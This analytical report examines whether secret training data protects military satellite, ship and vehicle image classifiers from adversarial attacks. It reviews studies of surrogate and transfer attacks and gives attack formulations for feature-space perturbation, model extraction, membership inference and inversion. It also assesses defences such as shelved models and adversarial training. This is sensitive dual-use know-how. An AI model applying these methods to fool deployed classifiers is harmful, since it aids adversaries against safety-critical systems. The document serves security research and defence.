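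The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no army has used an adversarial pattern if the public would be unlikely to hear about it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an army has already used one. If the public would have learned of it 80 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 8 percent (0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08). If the public would have learned of it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. The 20 percent figure is probably closer for satellite reconnaissance, because both the images and the models are often secret.

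## Measuring what an attacker loses without the training data

The secrecy that would keep the public from hearing about a fooled classifier also hampers the attacker. An opponent who can't test a pattern on the real model has to design it on a surrogate model and hope that the attack transfers. If the training images are secret too, the attacker has to train the surrogate on other pictures. In tests by RAND researchers, the attacker lost little by doing this. But the tests used tiny everyday photographs, and the attacker's pictures were probably very similar to the target's. Tests on ships, vehicles and satellite images have had more mixed results.

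### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker builds a surrogate by gathering pictures like those the target will see, labeling them and training a network on them. The attacker has this network's weights, so any white-box method will work on it, including the gradient-sign formula. The attacker then uses the resulting pictures or patterns against the target. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) lists the surrogate model, the data used to train it, and the algorithm that computes the attack as factors that affect whether they transfer. Keeping the target's training data secret interferes only with the second factor, the surrogate's training data.

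An attacker who can query the target classifier has an easier job, because they can use its outputs as labels for their own images. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* describes surrogate attacks of this kind, which combine a sample of the target's data with its outputs. Opponents of a reconnaissance agency will rarely see any outputs, so they have to label the images themselves.

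A simple calculation shows how good a surrogate has to be. Take the toy aircraft classifier again, with its 10,000 pixel weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and its cut-off at a score of zero. The attacker can't see these weights but has trained a surrogate of the same form, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. Where the two models' weights have the same sign, the shift also lowers the target's score. Elsewhere it raises the score. If the signs agree for a share a of the pixels, the target's score falls by:

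ε × 0.01 × 10,000 × (2a − 1) = 100ε(2a − 1)

With ε at 0.01 and perfect agreement, the score falls by 1.0, the same as in a white-box attack. With 90 percent agreement it falls by 0.8, which is still enough to flip the label of an image that scored 0.6. With 70 percent agreement it falls by 0.4, and that image keeps its label. With 50 percent agreement, the level expected by chance, the attack has no effect.

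The attacker can make up for a poor surrogate by changing the picture more. At 70 percent agreement, any ε above 0.015 changes the same image's classification. At 60 percent, ε must exceed 0.03, or about eight brightness levels out of 255, half of what GeoThreat allowed. So unless agreement is close to chance, a poor surrogate mostly makes the attack more visible.

Real networks trained separately agree more than they would by chance. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports that attacks transfer even between models trained on different datasets, and that nobody knows exactly why. It cites Ilyas and colleagues, who suggest that the weakness comes more from the data than from the network. On this view, pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and any network trained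 on those pictures tends to rely on these patterns.

If that is right, an attacker can use other images with the same faint patterns instead of the target's training images. Different images of parked aircraft from a similar satellite would probably work. Photographs of aircraft taken from the ground might not, and radar images almost certainly wouldn't.

### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues trained their target on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour photographs. Each is 32 pixels square and shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, a truck or a ship. The target labelled 73 percent of clean photographs correctly. Other networks do much better, but the researchers chose a small, fast one because they had many models to train.

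The researchers made 10,000 adversarial pictures with the gradient-sign method, using photographs that weren't in the target's training data. They ran five versions of the attack, which differed only in what the attacker knew. The attacker with full knowledge had the target's weights and cut its accuracy to 8 percent. The other four had to train a surrogate model. Some of them had the target's training data, and some knew its architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Attackers who didn't know the architecture always used a different one for their surrogate. The table shows the target's accuracy under these four attacks.

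| | Architecture known | Architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the target's training data | 10% | 16% |
| Attacker has only its own data | 15% | 18% |

Withholding the training data reduced the target's accuracy loss by five percentage points when the attacker knew the architecture, and by two when the attacker didn't. Withholding the architecture reduced the loss slightly more, by six points when the attacker had the training data and by three when the attacker didn't. An attacker who had neither still cut accuracy by 55 points, which is 85 percent of the drop caused by an attacker who had the model's weights.

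The researchers then repeated this last attack but heavily blurred the surrogate's training images, to imitate an opponent with a different or less sharp sensor. The target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent.

These differences may be small partly because the attack was so strong. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Every version of the attack pushed the target's accuracy close to that level or below it. Zhang and colleagues don't say how much the attack could change each pixel. If the changes were large, even a poor surrogate would have been good enough, as in the toy calculation, and a fainter attack might have shown a wider gap between the attackers.

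The figures are also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues give a single result for each attack, and retraining the same networks from a different random start could move it by a percentage point or so, so the difference between 15 and 16 percent means very little. It is unclear how wrong the guess about the architecture was. In the main text, the target has 64 hidden layers and the surrogate has 32, but a note describes the target as a three-layer network, so 64 and 32 may refer to the width of the layers.

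The main limitation is the attacker's "own" data, whose source Zhang and colleagues don't give. They suggest that the attack without the target's data did so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which let the attacker train a model much like the target. That explanation makes sense only if the attacker's pictures also came from CIFAR-10 or something very close to it. Those pictures would then have shown the same ten kinds of object, photographed in similar ways and shrunk to the same size.

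So the experiment measures the value of hiding particular images, but not of hiding a kind of image the attacker can't collect. Suppose an air force trains a model on commercial satellite images of an opponent's bombers. The opponent owns the bombers and can buy images from the same satellite, so hiding the air force's copies would probably achieve as little as it did in RAND's test. If the images come from a secret infrared satellite, the opponent may have nothing similar to train on. Blurring doesn't reproduce this situation, because a blurred photograph of a dog still has the dog's colours and rough outline.

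Zhang and colleagues call the attacker's gain from such details "minor" and expect it to vary from case to case. They still advise the Pentagon to protect its training data, and they recommend that it repeat the experiment on models in actual use.

### Ships and vehicles

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested an attacker whose data differed more from the target's. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) used ordinary photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts. They trained three classifiers on a broad set of 93,000 pictures of military and civilian ships, and others on a narrow set of 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships. All the classifiers were ResNets with 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers.

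The researchers then trained another network to draw a pattern that would make an 18-layer classifier label a frigate as civilian. They pasted the pattern digitally onto part of the ship. As a check, they also pasted checkerboards and pieces of cruise ships onto the same area. Neither fooled any of the classifiers, so covering part of a frigate wasn't enough by itself.

The pattern designed on the narrow 18-layer classifier fooled that classifier on five of six test pictures. It fooled the narrow 34-layer classifier on only one of the six, although both had learned from the same 3,600 photographs. Changing the network therefore removed most of the attack's power without any change in the training data. The pattern had no effect on any of the three classifiers trained on the broad set, but the attacker's lack of the right training pictures may explain only a small part of that failure.

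In the opposite direction, a pattern designed on the broad 18-layer classifier fooled the narrow 18-layer one on one of six pictures. Løkken and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the datasets, since the narrow surrogate's training data lacked most of the ship types in the broad classifiers' data. They call these results somewhat inconclusive, and six pictures are too few to settle the matter. A pattern that worked on a third of all frigates would still fail on all six pictures about 9 percent of the time.

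Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, asked how many images an attacker needs if they already have the model's weights. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), they trained YOLOv3 detectors on video of nine military and civilian vehicles, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. Their digital attack added the same faint pattern to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255.

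One pattern was designed using pictures of only two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, then tested on the other seven. In daytime infrared video, it cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) by a median of 97 percent. A second pattern, designed only on vehicles 1,500 metres away, cut mAP at other ranges by a median of 90 percent, although the paper's abstract gives over 95 percent for both tests. Random noise of the same strength cut mAP by about 1 percent. An opponent who has stolen a model therefore needs very few pictures to attack it, and keeping the rest of the training set secret would hardly help.

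The TNO study also comes closest to testing an attacker who has the wrong kind of image. The researchers trained separate detectors for daylight video, daytime infrared and night-time infrared. Each pattern cut the mAP of the detector it was designed on by 75 to 97 percent on average. When they applied a pattern to another sensor's video and detector, the mAP fell by only 2 to 42 percent. Patterns carried over best between the two kinds of infrared and worst from daylight to infrared.

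The vehicles and the architecture were the same throughout, so the attacker lacked only the target's weights and video from the right sensor. Without them, some of the patterns were useless. The daylight pattern lowered the daytime infrared detector's mAP by 7 percent, less than the 16 percent drop from a working infrared pattern whose pixels had been shuffled at random.

This is decent evidence that hiding a whole kind of image protects a model much better than hiding particular images. It would be stronger if van Lier and colleagues had also tried each pattern on a second detector trained on the same sensor's video. Without that test, some of the loss may have come from the change of weights rather than the change of sensor. An attacker who knew the target used infrared could also have trained a surrogate on public infrared video, as the researchers did.

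### Overhead images

Transfer rates on overhead images vary greatly even when the surrogate and the target are trained on the same dataset, as in the fog tests by Zhuang and colleagues. The rates depend partly on the target. When Ma and colleagues used other networks to design clouds, AlexNet, the oldest of their classifiers, mislabelled 79 percent of the cloudy NWPU images on average.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports far less transfer. The models it tests compare two pictures of the same place and label what has changed. White-box attacks succeeded 88 percent of the time, but attacks designed on one model and used on another succeeded only 4 percent of the time on average, although the models were apparently trained on the same data. Transfer was often highest between models with related encoders, the part of a network that turns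 a picture into a list of numbers. An attacker with a complete copy of a secret training set could therefore still fail almost every time if they used a plain attack designed on a network unlike the target's.

GeoThreat, an attack by Fu and colleagues, used five public CLIP models as surrogates and none of the targets' training data, yet it succeeded 71 to 75 percent of the time against the specialist models GeoChat and TeoChat.

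Earlier attack methods did much worse than GeoThreat with the same information. When the researchers altered UC Merced pictures and tested them on GeoChat, a simple attack designed on a single CLIP model succeeded 4 to 16 percent of the time. The same attack designed on all five succeeded 30 percent of the time, and GeoThreat succeeded 72 percent of the time. GeoChat's training data were equally secret in every test, but a developer who had tried only the simple attack would have thought the model fairly safe. Any measurement of how much secrecy protects a model can therefore go out of date as attacks improve.

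Surrogates don't always need training pictures similar to the target's, either. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) used autoencoders as surrogates. These learn to rebuild pictures, so they need no labels. The attacks worked on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and transferred better when the surrogate had learned from paintings. This result may differ from TNO's because a painting of a dog has much the same colours and edges as a photograph of one, while an infrared image records heat.

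### When the target starts from a public model

GeoChat may have been an easy target because it is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, whose image encoder is a CLIP model similar to the ones the attacker used. Many private models have the same weakness because developers often fine-tune a public base model on their own images.

Such a private model amounts to h(g(x)). Here g is the base model, which turns the picture x into a list of numbers, and h is the private part, which turns the list into a label. An attacker can download g and solve:

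maximize over δ: ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖, with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here δ is the change to the picture, and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. The attacker chooses δ to move the list as far as possible from its normal value, which requires neither h nor any labels. If fine-tuning has altered g only slightly, h receives the wrong list and will probably give the wrong answer. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* to attack models that shared a base model but did quite different jobs, such as classifying pictures and estimating depth.

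The most direct evidence on private fine-tuning data comes from *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public base models, using four datasets and four methods. They attacked the models with different amounts of information about them. Having the base model's weights was "functionally equivalent" to having all the other information about the target, such as its fine-tuning method and data.

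This means that an attacker who knows which public model the target started from gains about as much as one who knows everything else about how its developers made it, though the attack doesn't always work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same 352 models, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. Both concern image classification in general, and a base model that an agency had retrained heavily on radar images might behave differently.

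*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used public CLIP models to design altered pictures that fooled closed commercial models. In some cases, these models failed to recognize the original and the altered picture as the same image, even when shown them side by side. The researchers think the attack transfers because it changes what the picture seems to depict to many models, rather than exploiting the quirks of one network. They expect it to work on any model that represents images much as CLIP does.

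Both this attack and GeoThreat aim for a particular wrong answer. A 2017 study by Liu and colleagues, cited in the cybersecurity survey, found that such attacks rarely produce the intended label when transferred to another model. That finding gave reason to think that an opponent without the weights could hide a launcher but couldn't make an apartment block pass as a barracks. It is weaker evidence for that now, at least for models related to CLIP.

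One public base model can also expose many private ones to attack. In *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models that read brain signals, attacks designed on a public encoder can work on private versions of it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a public image encoder without knowing what its users do with it, and aims for an attack that still works after they fine-tune it.

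However, a shared starting point doesn't guarantee transfer. TNO's detectors all started from the same public weights, but patterns carried over poorly from one sensor to another. Van Lier and colleagues had retrained every layer on very different video, which probably moved the detectors further apart than light fine-tuning would have. They also designed their patterns on the finished detectors. Attacks designed directly on the public model, which they didn't try, might have transferred better.

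RAND's experiment directly compares attackers with and without the target's training data, but it used everyday photographs. A similar experiment with satellite images would need fairly modest resources. Researchers could train a target classifier on one satellite's images, then train surrogates on the same images, on other images from that satellite, and on images from a different satellite. Repeating the attack at several strengths would show whether a strong attack had hidden differences between the surrogates.

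The table compares the results so far. The studies measure success in different ways, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study and images | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, everyday photographs | The target's weights | Accuracy fell from 73% to 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The training data, but not the architecture | Accuracy fell to 16% |
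| Zhang and colleagues | The architecture, but not the training data | Accuracy fell to 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neither, but similar pictures | Accuracy fell to 18% |
| Løkken and colleagues, ships | The target's weights | 5 of 6 frigates labelled civilian |
| Løkken and colleagues | The training data, but a shallower network (18 layers against 34) | 1 of 6 |
| Løkken and colleagues | Much narrower data than the target's | 0 of 6 |
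| Van Lier and colleagues, vehicles | The target's weights and pictures of two vehicles | mAP fell by 75–97% on average |
| Van Lier and colleagues | The architecture and another sensor's video | mAP fell by 2–42% on average |
| *Semantic Change Detection*, overhead images | The target's weights | 88% success |
| *Semantic Change Detection* | Apparently the same data, but a different network | 4% success |
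| Zhuang and colleagues, overhead images | The training data, but different networks | 52% and 84% success |
| Fu and colleagues, overhead images | Public CLIP models and none of the target's training data | 71–75% success on two specialist models |

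## The arguments for and against keeping training data secret

RAND used everyday photographs, not satellite images, to compare attackers who had the target model's training data with attackers who did not. An armed force that wants to know whether secrecy protects its satellite models therefore still has to rely partly on argument. An agency can hide the images, the labels, the trained model's weights, and the details of the sensor and processing, and each would help an opponent in a different way, but people arguing about secrecy often treat them all as "the data".

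### What an agency can hide

An opponent that obtained the training images could train a surrogate model on them without collecting any of its own. It could also see which of its bases the agency had photographed, how sharp the pictures were and what they left out. Comiter warns that a model won't work properly in situations its training data doesn't cover. If every picture of a launcher showed it on bare ground, the opponent might park its launchers in snow.

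The labels and the list of target types show what the agency is looking for. An opponent who wants a launcher to pass as a civilian lorry needs to know whether the model has a label for lorries. The labels would also reveal the analysts' mistakes. If the analysts had marked a dozen inflatable launchers as real, the opponent would know its decoys worked.

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can carry out a white-box attack. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) altered a photograph of a university building. A common image classifier labeled the original a castle with 86 percent confidence and the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the two look the same to a person. The attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second, because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier and didn't have to train one.

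Lohn, who also worked on the RAND study, compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using its model to design camouflage against similar drones. Even without a copy of the model, an attacker has a good chance of making other classifiers mislabel the picture, but making them give a specific wrong label, such as "triceratops", is harder. The weights are therefore most useful to an opponent who needs one particular error, such as an apartment block labelled as a barracks.

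An attacker who knows the sensor settings and processing, such as the wavelengths, ground sample distance, haze correction and tile size, can predict what a pattern on the ground will look like when it reaches the model. RAND's printed patches failed in the desert even though the team had the model's weights, probably because the patterns were the wrong scale. For a physical attack, the sensor and processing details could matter more than the training images. But an agency that uses commercial satellites can't hide most of these details, because an opponent can measure them in images bought from the same company.

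### Why guard something of minor value?

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting its models' weights and training data. They argue that an opponent generally has to spend more on its attack for each piece of information it lacks. But in a note in the same study, they call the advantage such details give an attacker minor and advise the Pentagon to weigh it against the cost of secrecy.

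Many of an agency's satellite images are already secret because of what they show, so keeping the training copies secret costs little extra. In RAND's test, an attacker who knew the architecture did five percentage points more damage with the target's data than without it. That difference is reason enough not to post the data online, but it hardly justifies the expense of building a new classified data centre.

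Keeping the training data secret adds a modest amount of work for an opponent, who must label its own data. In a hypothetical case where it needs 100,000 labelled objects and each takes 30 seconds, the labelling would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. That might deter a militia, but a state that can afford missile launchers could also hire a few labellers.

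RAND's advice also makes more sense if both the weights and the data are kept secret. In the same test, an attacker who had the training data and knew the architecture could train a copy of the model that worked almost as well as the real weights, so guarding the weights achieves little if the data leaks. Secret data also offers little protection if the weights leak, because van Lier and colleagues, who had their detectors' weights, needed pictures of only two vehicles to design a pattern that worked on seven others.

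Secrecy also protects information unrelated to adversarial examples. Training images show which places an agency's satellites photograph, how often, and what is visible in the pictures. An opponent who learned that the agency's analysts had never managed to label anything under a certain kind of netting would have reason to use more of it. An agency could reasonably keep its images secret for this reason alone, even if it thought surrogate attacks posed no practical threat.

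### The opponent owns the aircraft

Comiter gives the clearest argument that secrecy can fail. In this example, a country trains a model to classify an adversary's aircraft from their radar signatures, the characteristic echoes that each type returns. The country collects the data itself, encrypts it and detects every attempt to break in. The adversary never sees the data, but it owns the aircraft, so it can record their echoes with its own radar, train a classifier on the recordings and design an attack on that classifier.

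In some ways, the adversary can build a better dataset than the agency. It can photograph its own bombers from every side, in any weather and with any load of weapons, and it knows the correct label for every image. The agency can only use images of whatever was on the tarmac when a satellite passed over. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a similar attacker, who lacks the training data but has other data with the same statistical make-up. NIST calls this a common assumption in research on attackers with partial knowledge.

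Comiter uses the example as part of a proposed "AI suitability test", which asks how easy a system is to attack, how much damage an attack would do and whether the organization has an alternative. Comiter suggests that if an opponent can rebuild the data this easily, the task may not suit AI at all. That seems too strong for satellite images, because an agency that gave up its detectors would have to leave most of its images unexamined.

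The example is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is weaker when the sensor is unfamiliar to the adversary. The adversary's own radar may use a different frequency or view the ground at a different angle, which changes the echoes. In tests by van Lier and colleagues, patterns designed using one sensor's video were much less effective against detectors that used another sensor. A country with its own radar satellites, or the money to buy commercial radar images, could approximate the secret images more closely. Secrecy should therefore protect a model best when its images come from a sensor with no commercial equivalent, at least until the adversary works out what the sensor records.

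Owning aircraft also doesn't help an opponent much when it wants to imitate someone else's. For example, it might want its decoys to pass as a neighbour's new fighter, so that the neighbour seems to be moving forces to the border. It would need good pictures of a fighter that it doesn't own and may never have seen up close, and the agency may have better ones. Making a bomber pass as an airliner is much easier, because anyone can photograph airliners.

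The model has also learned from the other images in its training set, such as those of other countries' aircraft, fuel lorries and empty tarmac. A surrogate trained only on the opponent's own bombers might distinguish bombers from other objects quite differently. The Norwegian ship tests provide tentative evidence for this, since a pattern designed on a narrow set of ships had no effect on classifiers trained on a broad one. However, that result is based on only six pictures, and an opponent can fill many of the gaps in its own training data with commercial images of other countries' airfields.

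Despite the aircraft example, Comiter recommends that organizations with critical systems share no training data by default and write down the reasons for any exception. He argues that knowing the dataset makes attacks significantly easier, while Zhang and colleagues call the advantage minor in their RAND study. They measured the advantage, but used photographs that an attacker could easily match. Comiter is probably closer to the truth about data that an opponent can't collect, and Zhang and colleagues about data that it can.

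### Copies outside the agency

Much useful training data was never secret. Zhang and colleagues trained overhead detectors on the public collections xView and Cars Overhead With Context, and a radar detector on a version of MSTAR. Comiter notes that MSTAR was released to help people build software that recognizes targets. An opponent can download all three, so if an agency has trained on them, the opponent already has part of its training set.

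However, public data doesn't guarantee a good surrogate. RAND's xView detector often labelled the team's Jeep as a building, so it would probably have made a poor surrogate. The MSTAR dataset shows only ten types of vehicle. An opponent would more likely start with public data and add its own pictures.

Armed forces also have good reasons to share their private data. Military datasets are slow and expensive to prepare, and in 2019 the Pentagon's chief information officer told Congress that shared data was part of the foundation of its AI work. Comiter objects that a single theft of shared data would help an opponent attack every system trained on it.

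Sharing a secret dataset among programmes increases the number of systems likely to be exposed. As a rough example, suppose ten programmes each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing the data they hold. If each has its own dataset, a loss exposes one system, and the expected number exposed per year is 0.2. If all ten share one dataset, the chance that at least one programme loses it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. Any loss then exposes all ten systems, so the expected number is about 1.8. However, separate datasets would be smaller, and the models trained on them would probably be worse.

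Comiter proposes two ways to limit the damage. An organization could encrypt each user's copy of the data differently, so that it can trace a leak to the person responsible. It could also keep a map of which systems use which data, so that administrators know at once which models are at risk after a theft. The map would save time if the organization had to retrain its models, though neither measure gets the data back.

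Training data can also leak during labelling. Someone has to draw a box around each launcher and name it, and Comiter expects armed forces to hand some of this work to outside firms or large numbers of non-experts, as Google did when it hired gig workers for Project Maven. These workers see both the images and the list of labels, so an opponent could learn a good deal by recruiting one of them. An agency can divide the work so that no one sees much of it, but even a few hundred images would show their resolution and what the agency wants to find.

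Captured equipment mostly exposes a model's weights. However, Comiter points out that some field equipment also stores data, because a drone or a weapon can't count on a radio link to a distant data centre. Whoever captured a drone could also use its model as a surrogate for any satellite model trained on the same dataset.

### What a model's answers give away

An attacker can also use a model's answers to copy it. In this method, called model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs and builds the copy from the outputs. An attacker could copy the toy aircraft classifier, with its 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, by submitting pictures that are black except for one white pixel. The black pixels count as zero, so the total equals the white pixel's weight, and the model answers "aircraft" only if that weight is positive. After 10,000 pictures, one for each pixel, the attacker has the whole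 model without having seen any training images.

Real networks have millions of interacting weights, so attackers don't normally work out each one separately. They submit varied pictures to the network and train a copy to give the same answers. Lohn says a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to determine how a model works. That is probably too few to copy a large detector exactly, but an approximate copy may be all the attacker needs.

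Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in the training data. It relies on the fact that models are often more confident about examples they trained on. In its simplest form, the attacker guesses that picture x was in the training data if:

L(f(x), y) < τ

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the correct label, L is the loss and τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. An opponent might use this test to learn whether the agency had trained on a picture of a particular submarine base, and so whether it had been watching that base.

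An opponent can test whether an image was used in training only if it already has that image or one very like it, so it can't test for images it has never seen from a secret satellite. It can test commercial images, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose it tests 10,000 images, of which the agency trained on 100, and the test flags 60 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the others. It then flags 60 training images and 990 others, so fewer than 6 percent of the flagged images are training images.

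An attacker without any pictures can try model inversion, which starts from a random image and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen label. Lohn compares this to a police artist gradually building up a suspect's face. If the label is "launcher", the result might show roughly what the model classifies as a launcher, which could help someone design a decoy.

All of these methods depend on the model's answers, which a foreign military usually can't get. NIST says that attacks on a model's privacy require query access unless the attacker already knows something about its data, architecture or weights. A cloud company sells query access to its customers, whereas a reconnaissance agency shows its detections to its own analysts. To learn how the model classified its decoys, an opponent would need someone inside the agency to pass on the answers, and that person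 could probably steal something more useful. Even with this help, collecting 1,000 answers from one decoy photographed four times a day would take 250 days, though using 50 decoys would reduce that to five days.

Commercial suppliers' models may be easier to query than the military's own. A foreign intelligence service could set up a company and pay a satellite firm to report the aircraft on its own country's airfields, if the firm's checks on new customers missed the connection. This would give the service slow and expensive query access to the firm's model, and it could use the results to train a copy. If NGA bought detections from the same firm, an attack designed on the copy might also cause errors in those detections.

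Someone who steals the weights also doesn't need access to the deployed system, because they can run the model themselves on as many pictures as they like. Lanier and colleagues ran their classifiers on pictures in this way to work out which city each one came from.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise, for example during training. For any one training image and any set S of possible finished models, it guarantees that:

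P(model in S, trained with the image) ≤ e^b · P(model in S, trained without it)

Here b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With b at 0.1, including the image makes any outcome at most about 11 percent more likely, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about whether it was there. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of images. Including 100 pictures of the same base could make an outcome up to e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, times more likely, which is too weak a limit to offer meaningful protection. Lohn also warns that the method protects an individual's contribution but doesn't hide traits shared by a whole group. This matters because an agency is more likely to want to hide its interest in the base than the presence of one picture.

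### Can a dataset work like a key?

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should assume the enemy will learn how its cipher system works. Messages should stay safe as long as the enemy lacks the key, a small secret that the army can easily change. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle throughout computer security. By this standard, an image model should withstand an opponent who knows everything about it except some replaceable secret.

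A training set makes a poor key because an attacker can still use an approximation of it. With a good cipher, one wrong digit in the key turns the message into gibberish. In the toy aircraft classifier, an attack designed on a surrogate that has the right sign for 90 percent of the weights keeps 80 percent of its strength. An agency can also change a cipher key in minutes, but collecting new pictures of a rare launcher could take years, and they would show the same launcher.

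Zhang and colleagues tested a defense they call shelved models, which is closer to a replaceable key. The defender splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. If the defender learns that someone has stolen the deployed model's weights, it switches to one of the other models. The thief's white-box attack then becomes a transfer attack on a model trained on different data.

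The drawback of splitting the training data among several models is that each learns from fewer pictures. RAND's single model, trained on all the data, was right 18 percent of the time under attack from someone who had neither its data nor its architecture. The researchers also trained three models, each on a third of the data, and these were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time under the same attack, hardly better than guessing. They conclude that splitting the data generally does more harm than good unless the defender has unlimited data, and may be worth it only when a white-box attack is very likely.

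Their figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a theft must be to justify the reserve. An attacker with stolen weights cut the single model's accuracy to 8 percent, compared with 18 percent for an attacker without them. If p is the chance that the attacker has the weights, the single model's average accuracy under attack is 18(1 − p) + 8p, or 18 − 10p. If the reserve models' accuracy is 11 percent, the two options are equal when p is 0.7. The defender would therefore need to think a theft at least 70 percent likely, assuming it noticed every theft immediately. The exact figure means little for satellite images, but the trade-off should be similar for rare targets, where an agency has few pictures to split.

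Retraining on the same data from a new random start would avoid the split, but it probably wouldn't help much. The stolen model would still share the new model's training data and architecture, and in RAND's test, having such a model was nearly as useful to an attacker as having the target model's weights.

A secret processing step looks more like a real key. In an extreme test, Zhang and colleagues shuffled each picture's pixels before the model received it, in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. Attacks became much less effective, no matter how much the attacker knew about the model. The pixels in even a 32-by-32 picture can be arranged in far more orders than anyone could try.

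But shuffling lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent, because this kind of network recognizes objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels. The loss would probably be larger for an object detector, which also has to locate the aircraft within the tile. If the model has to be trained on shuffled images, each new key requires training a new model, which is slower than changing a cipher key but much faster than collecting new images.

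Even a good result of this kind wouldn't give the assurance that people expect from a cipher. NIST says that cryptographers can often prove formally that a method is secure under certain conditions, but that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs. Someone who relies on a secret dataset or a secret shuffle has only the results of the attacks tried so far as evidence that it works.

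### The cost of testing behind closed doors

An agency that keeps its training data secret gives up some of the help outsiders could offer in finding flaws. A designer who has to hide only a key can publish everything else for them to examine. Because MSTAR is public, researchers without security clearances could study attacks on radar classifiers and find signs that the classifiers rely too much on the background. Opponents could also practise on MSTAR, but it is old, and defenders probably gained more from learning about the background problem than opponents gained from the practice.

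Outside testing matters because defences often look better than they are. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. An agency that ran a few standard attacks on a closed network could make the same mistake, and no outsider could point it out.

Secrecy also makes a model harder to use. Lohn notes that an agency can limit extraction and inversion by keeping the model on a classified server and showing its outputs only to cleared analysts, but that this restricts what the agency can do with the model. A unit in the field could get a satellite detector's warnings late or not at all. The Pentagon has complained of a similar restriction, that it can't train on classified data in commercial data centres.

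An agency can get some of the benefit of openness by giving a cleared team the weights, training images and processing details and asking it to attack the model. NIST says the main reason to study such white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. If the model holds up, the agency can still keep the data secret as an extra obstacle. If it doesn't, the agency learns how much it is relying on that secrecy. The team should also repeat the attack using a surrogate model trained on commercial images, which is closer to what an opponent could do without stealing anything.

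Official guidance treats confidentiality as a normal part of data security. The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* advises organizations to sort their data by sensitivity, limit who can use it, and encrypt it in storage, in transit and during processing. It also lists differential privacy as an available tool but warns that protecting against membership inference can reduce accuracy.

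NSA also says that an AI system's outputs should generally have the same classification as its inputs. For a model that processes secret images, this would keep the outputs from anyone trying to copy the model through queries. It would not protect a commercial model that processes unclassified images for many customers.

The three risks that the NSA examines in depth are problems in the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, where the images a model receives gradually stop resembling those it trained on. These risks mainly concern whether the data is sound, and an opponent can exploit any of them without reading the training set. NIST adds that encrypting data during training doesn't stop someone from extracting information from the finished model. The methods NIST considers most promising against adversarial examples, such as training on them with correct labels, change or check the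 model itself and don't require a secret dataset.

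## Tests of other defences

Adversarial training, which NIST counts among the most promising defences, means attacking a model while it is still learning. A program alters the training images to fool the current version of the model, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. In simplified form, it solves:

minimize over w: Σ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

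Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. The program has to search for the worst δ again each time the weights change. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. RAND's retraining with radar reflectors was a much simpler version, because the reflector stayed the same.

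### Training with few pictures

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on ordinary images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy losses of up to 20 percent, and one method for object detectors that cut mean average precision on clean images by 36 percent. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and a new camera site typically yields only hundreds of labelled pictures. When the researchers tried it on an aerial car detector, it was highly unstable and did badly in every test, so they left out the figures. An agency with a few hundred pictures of a rare launcher could run into the same problem.

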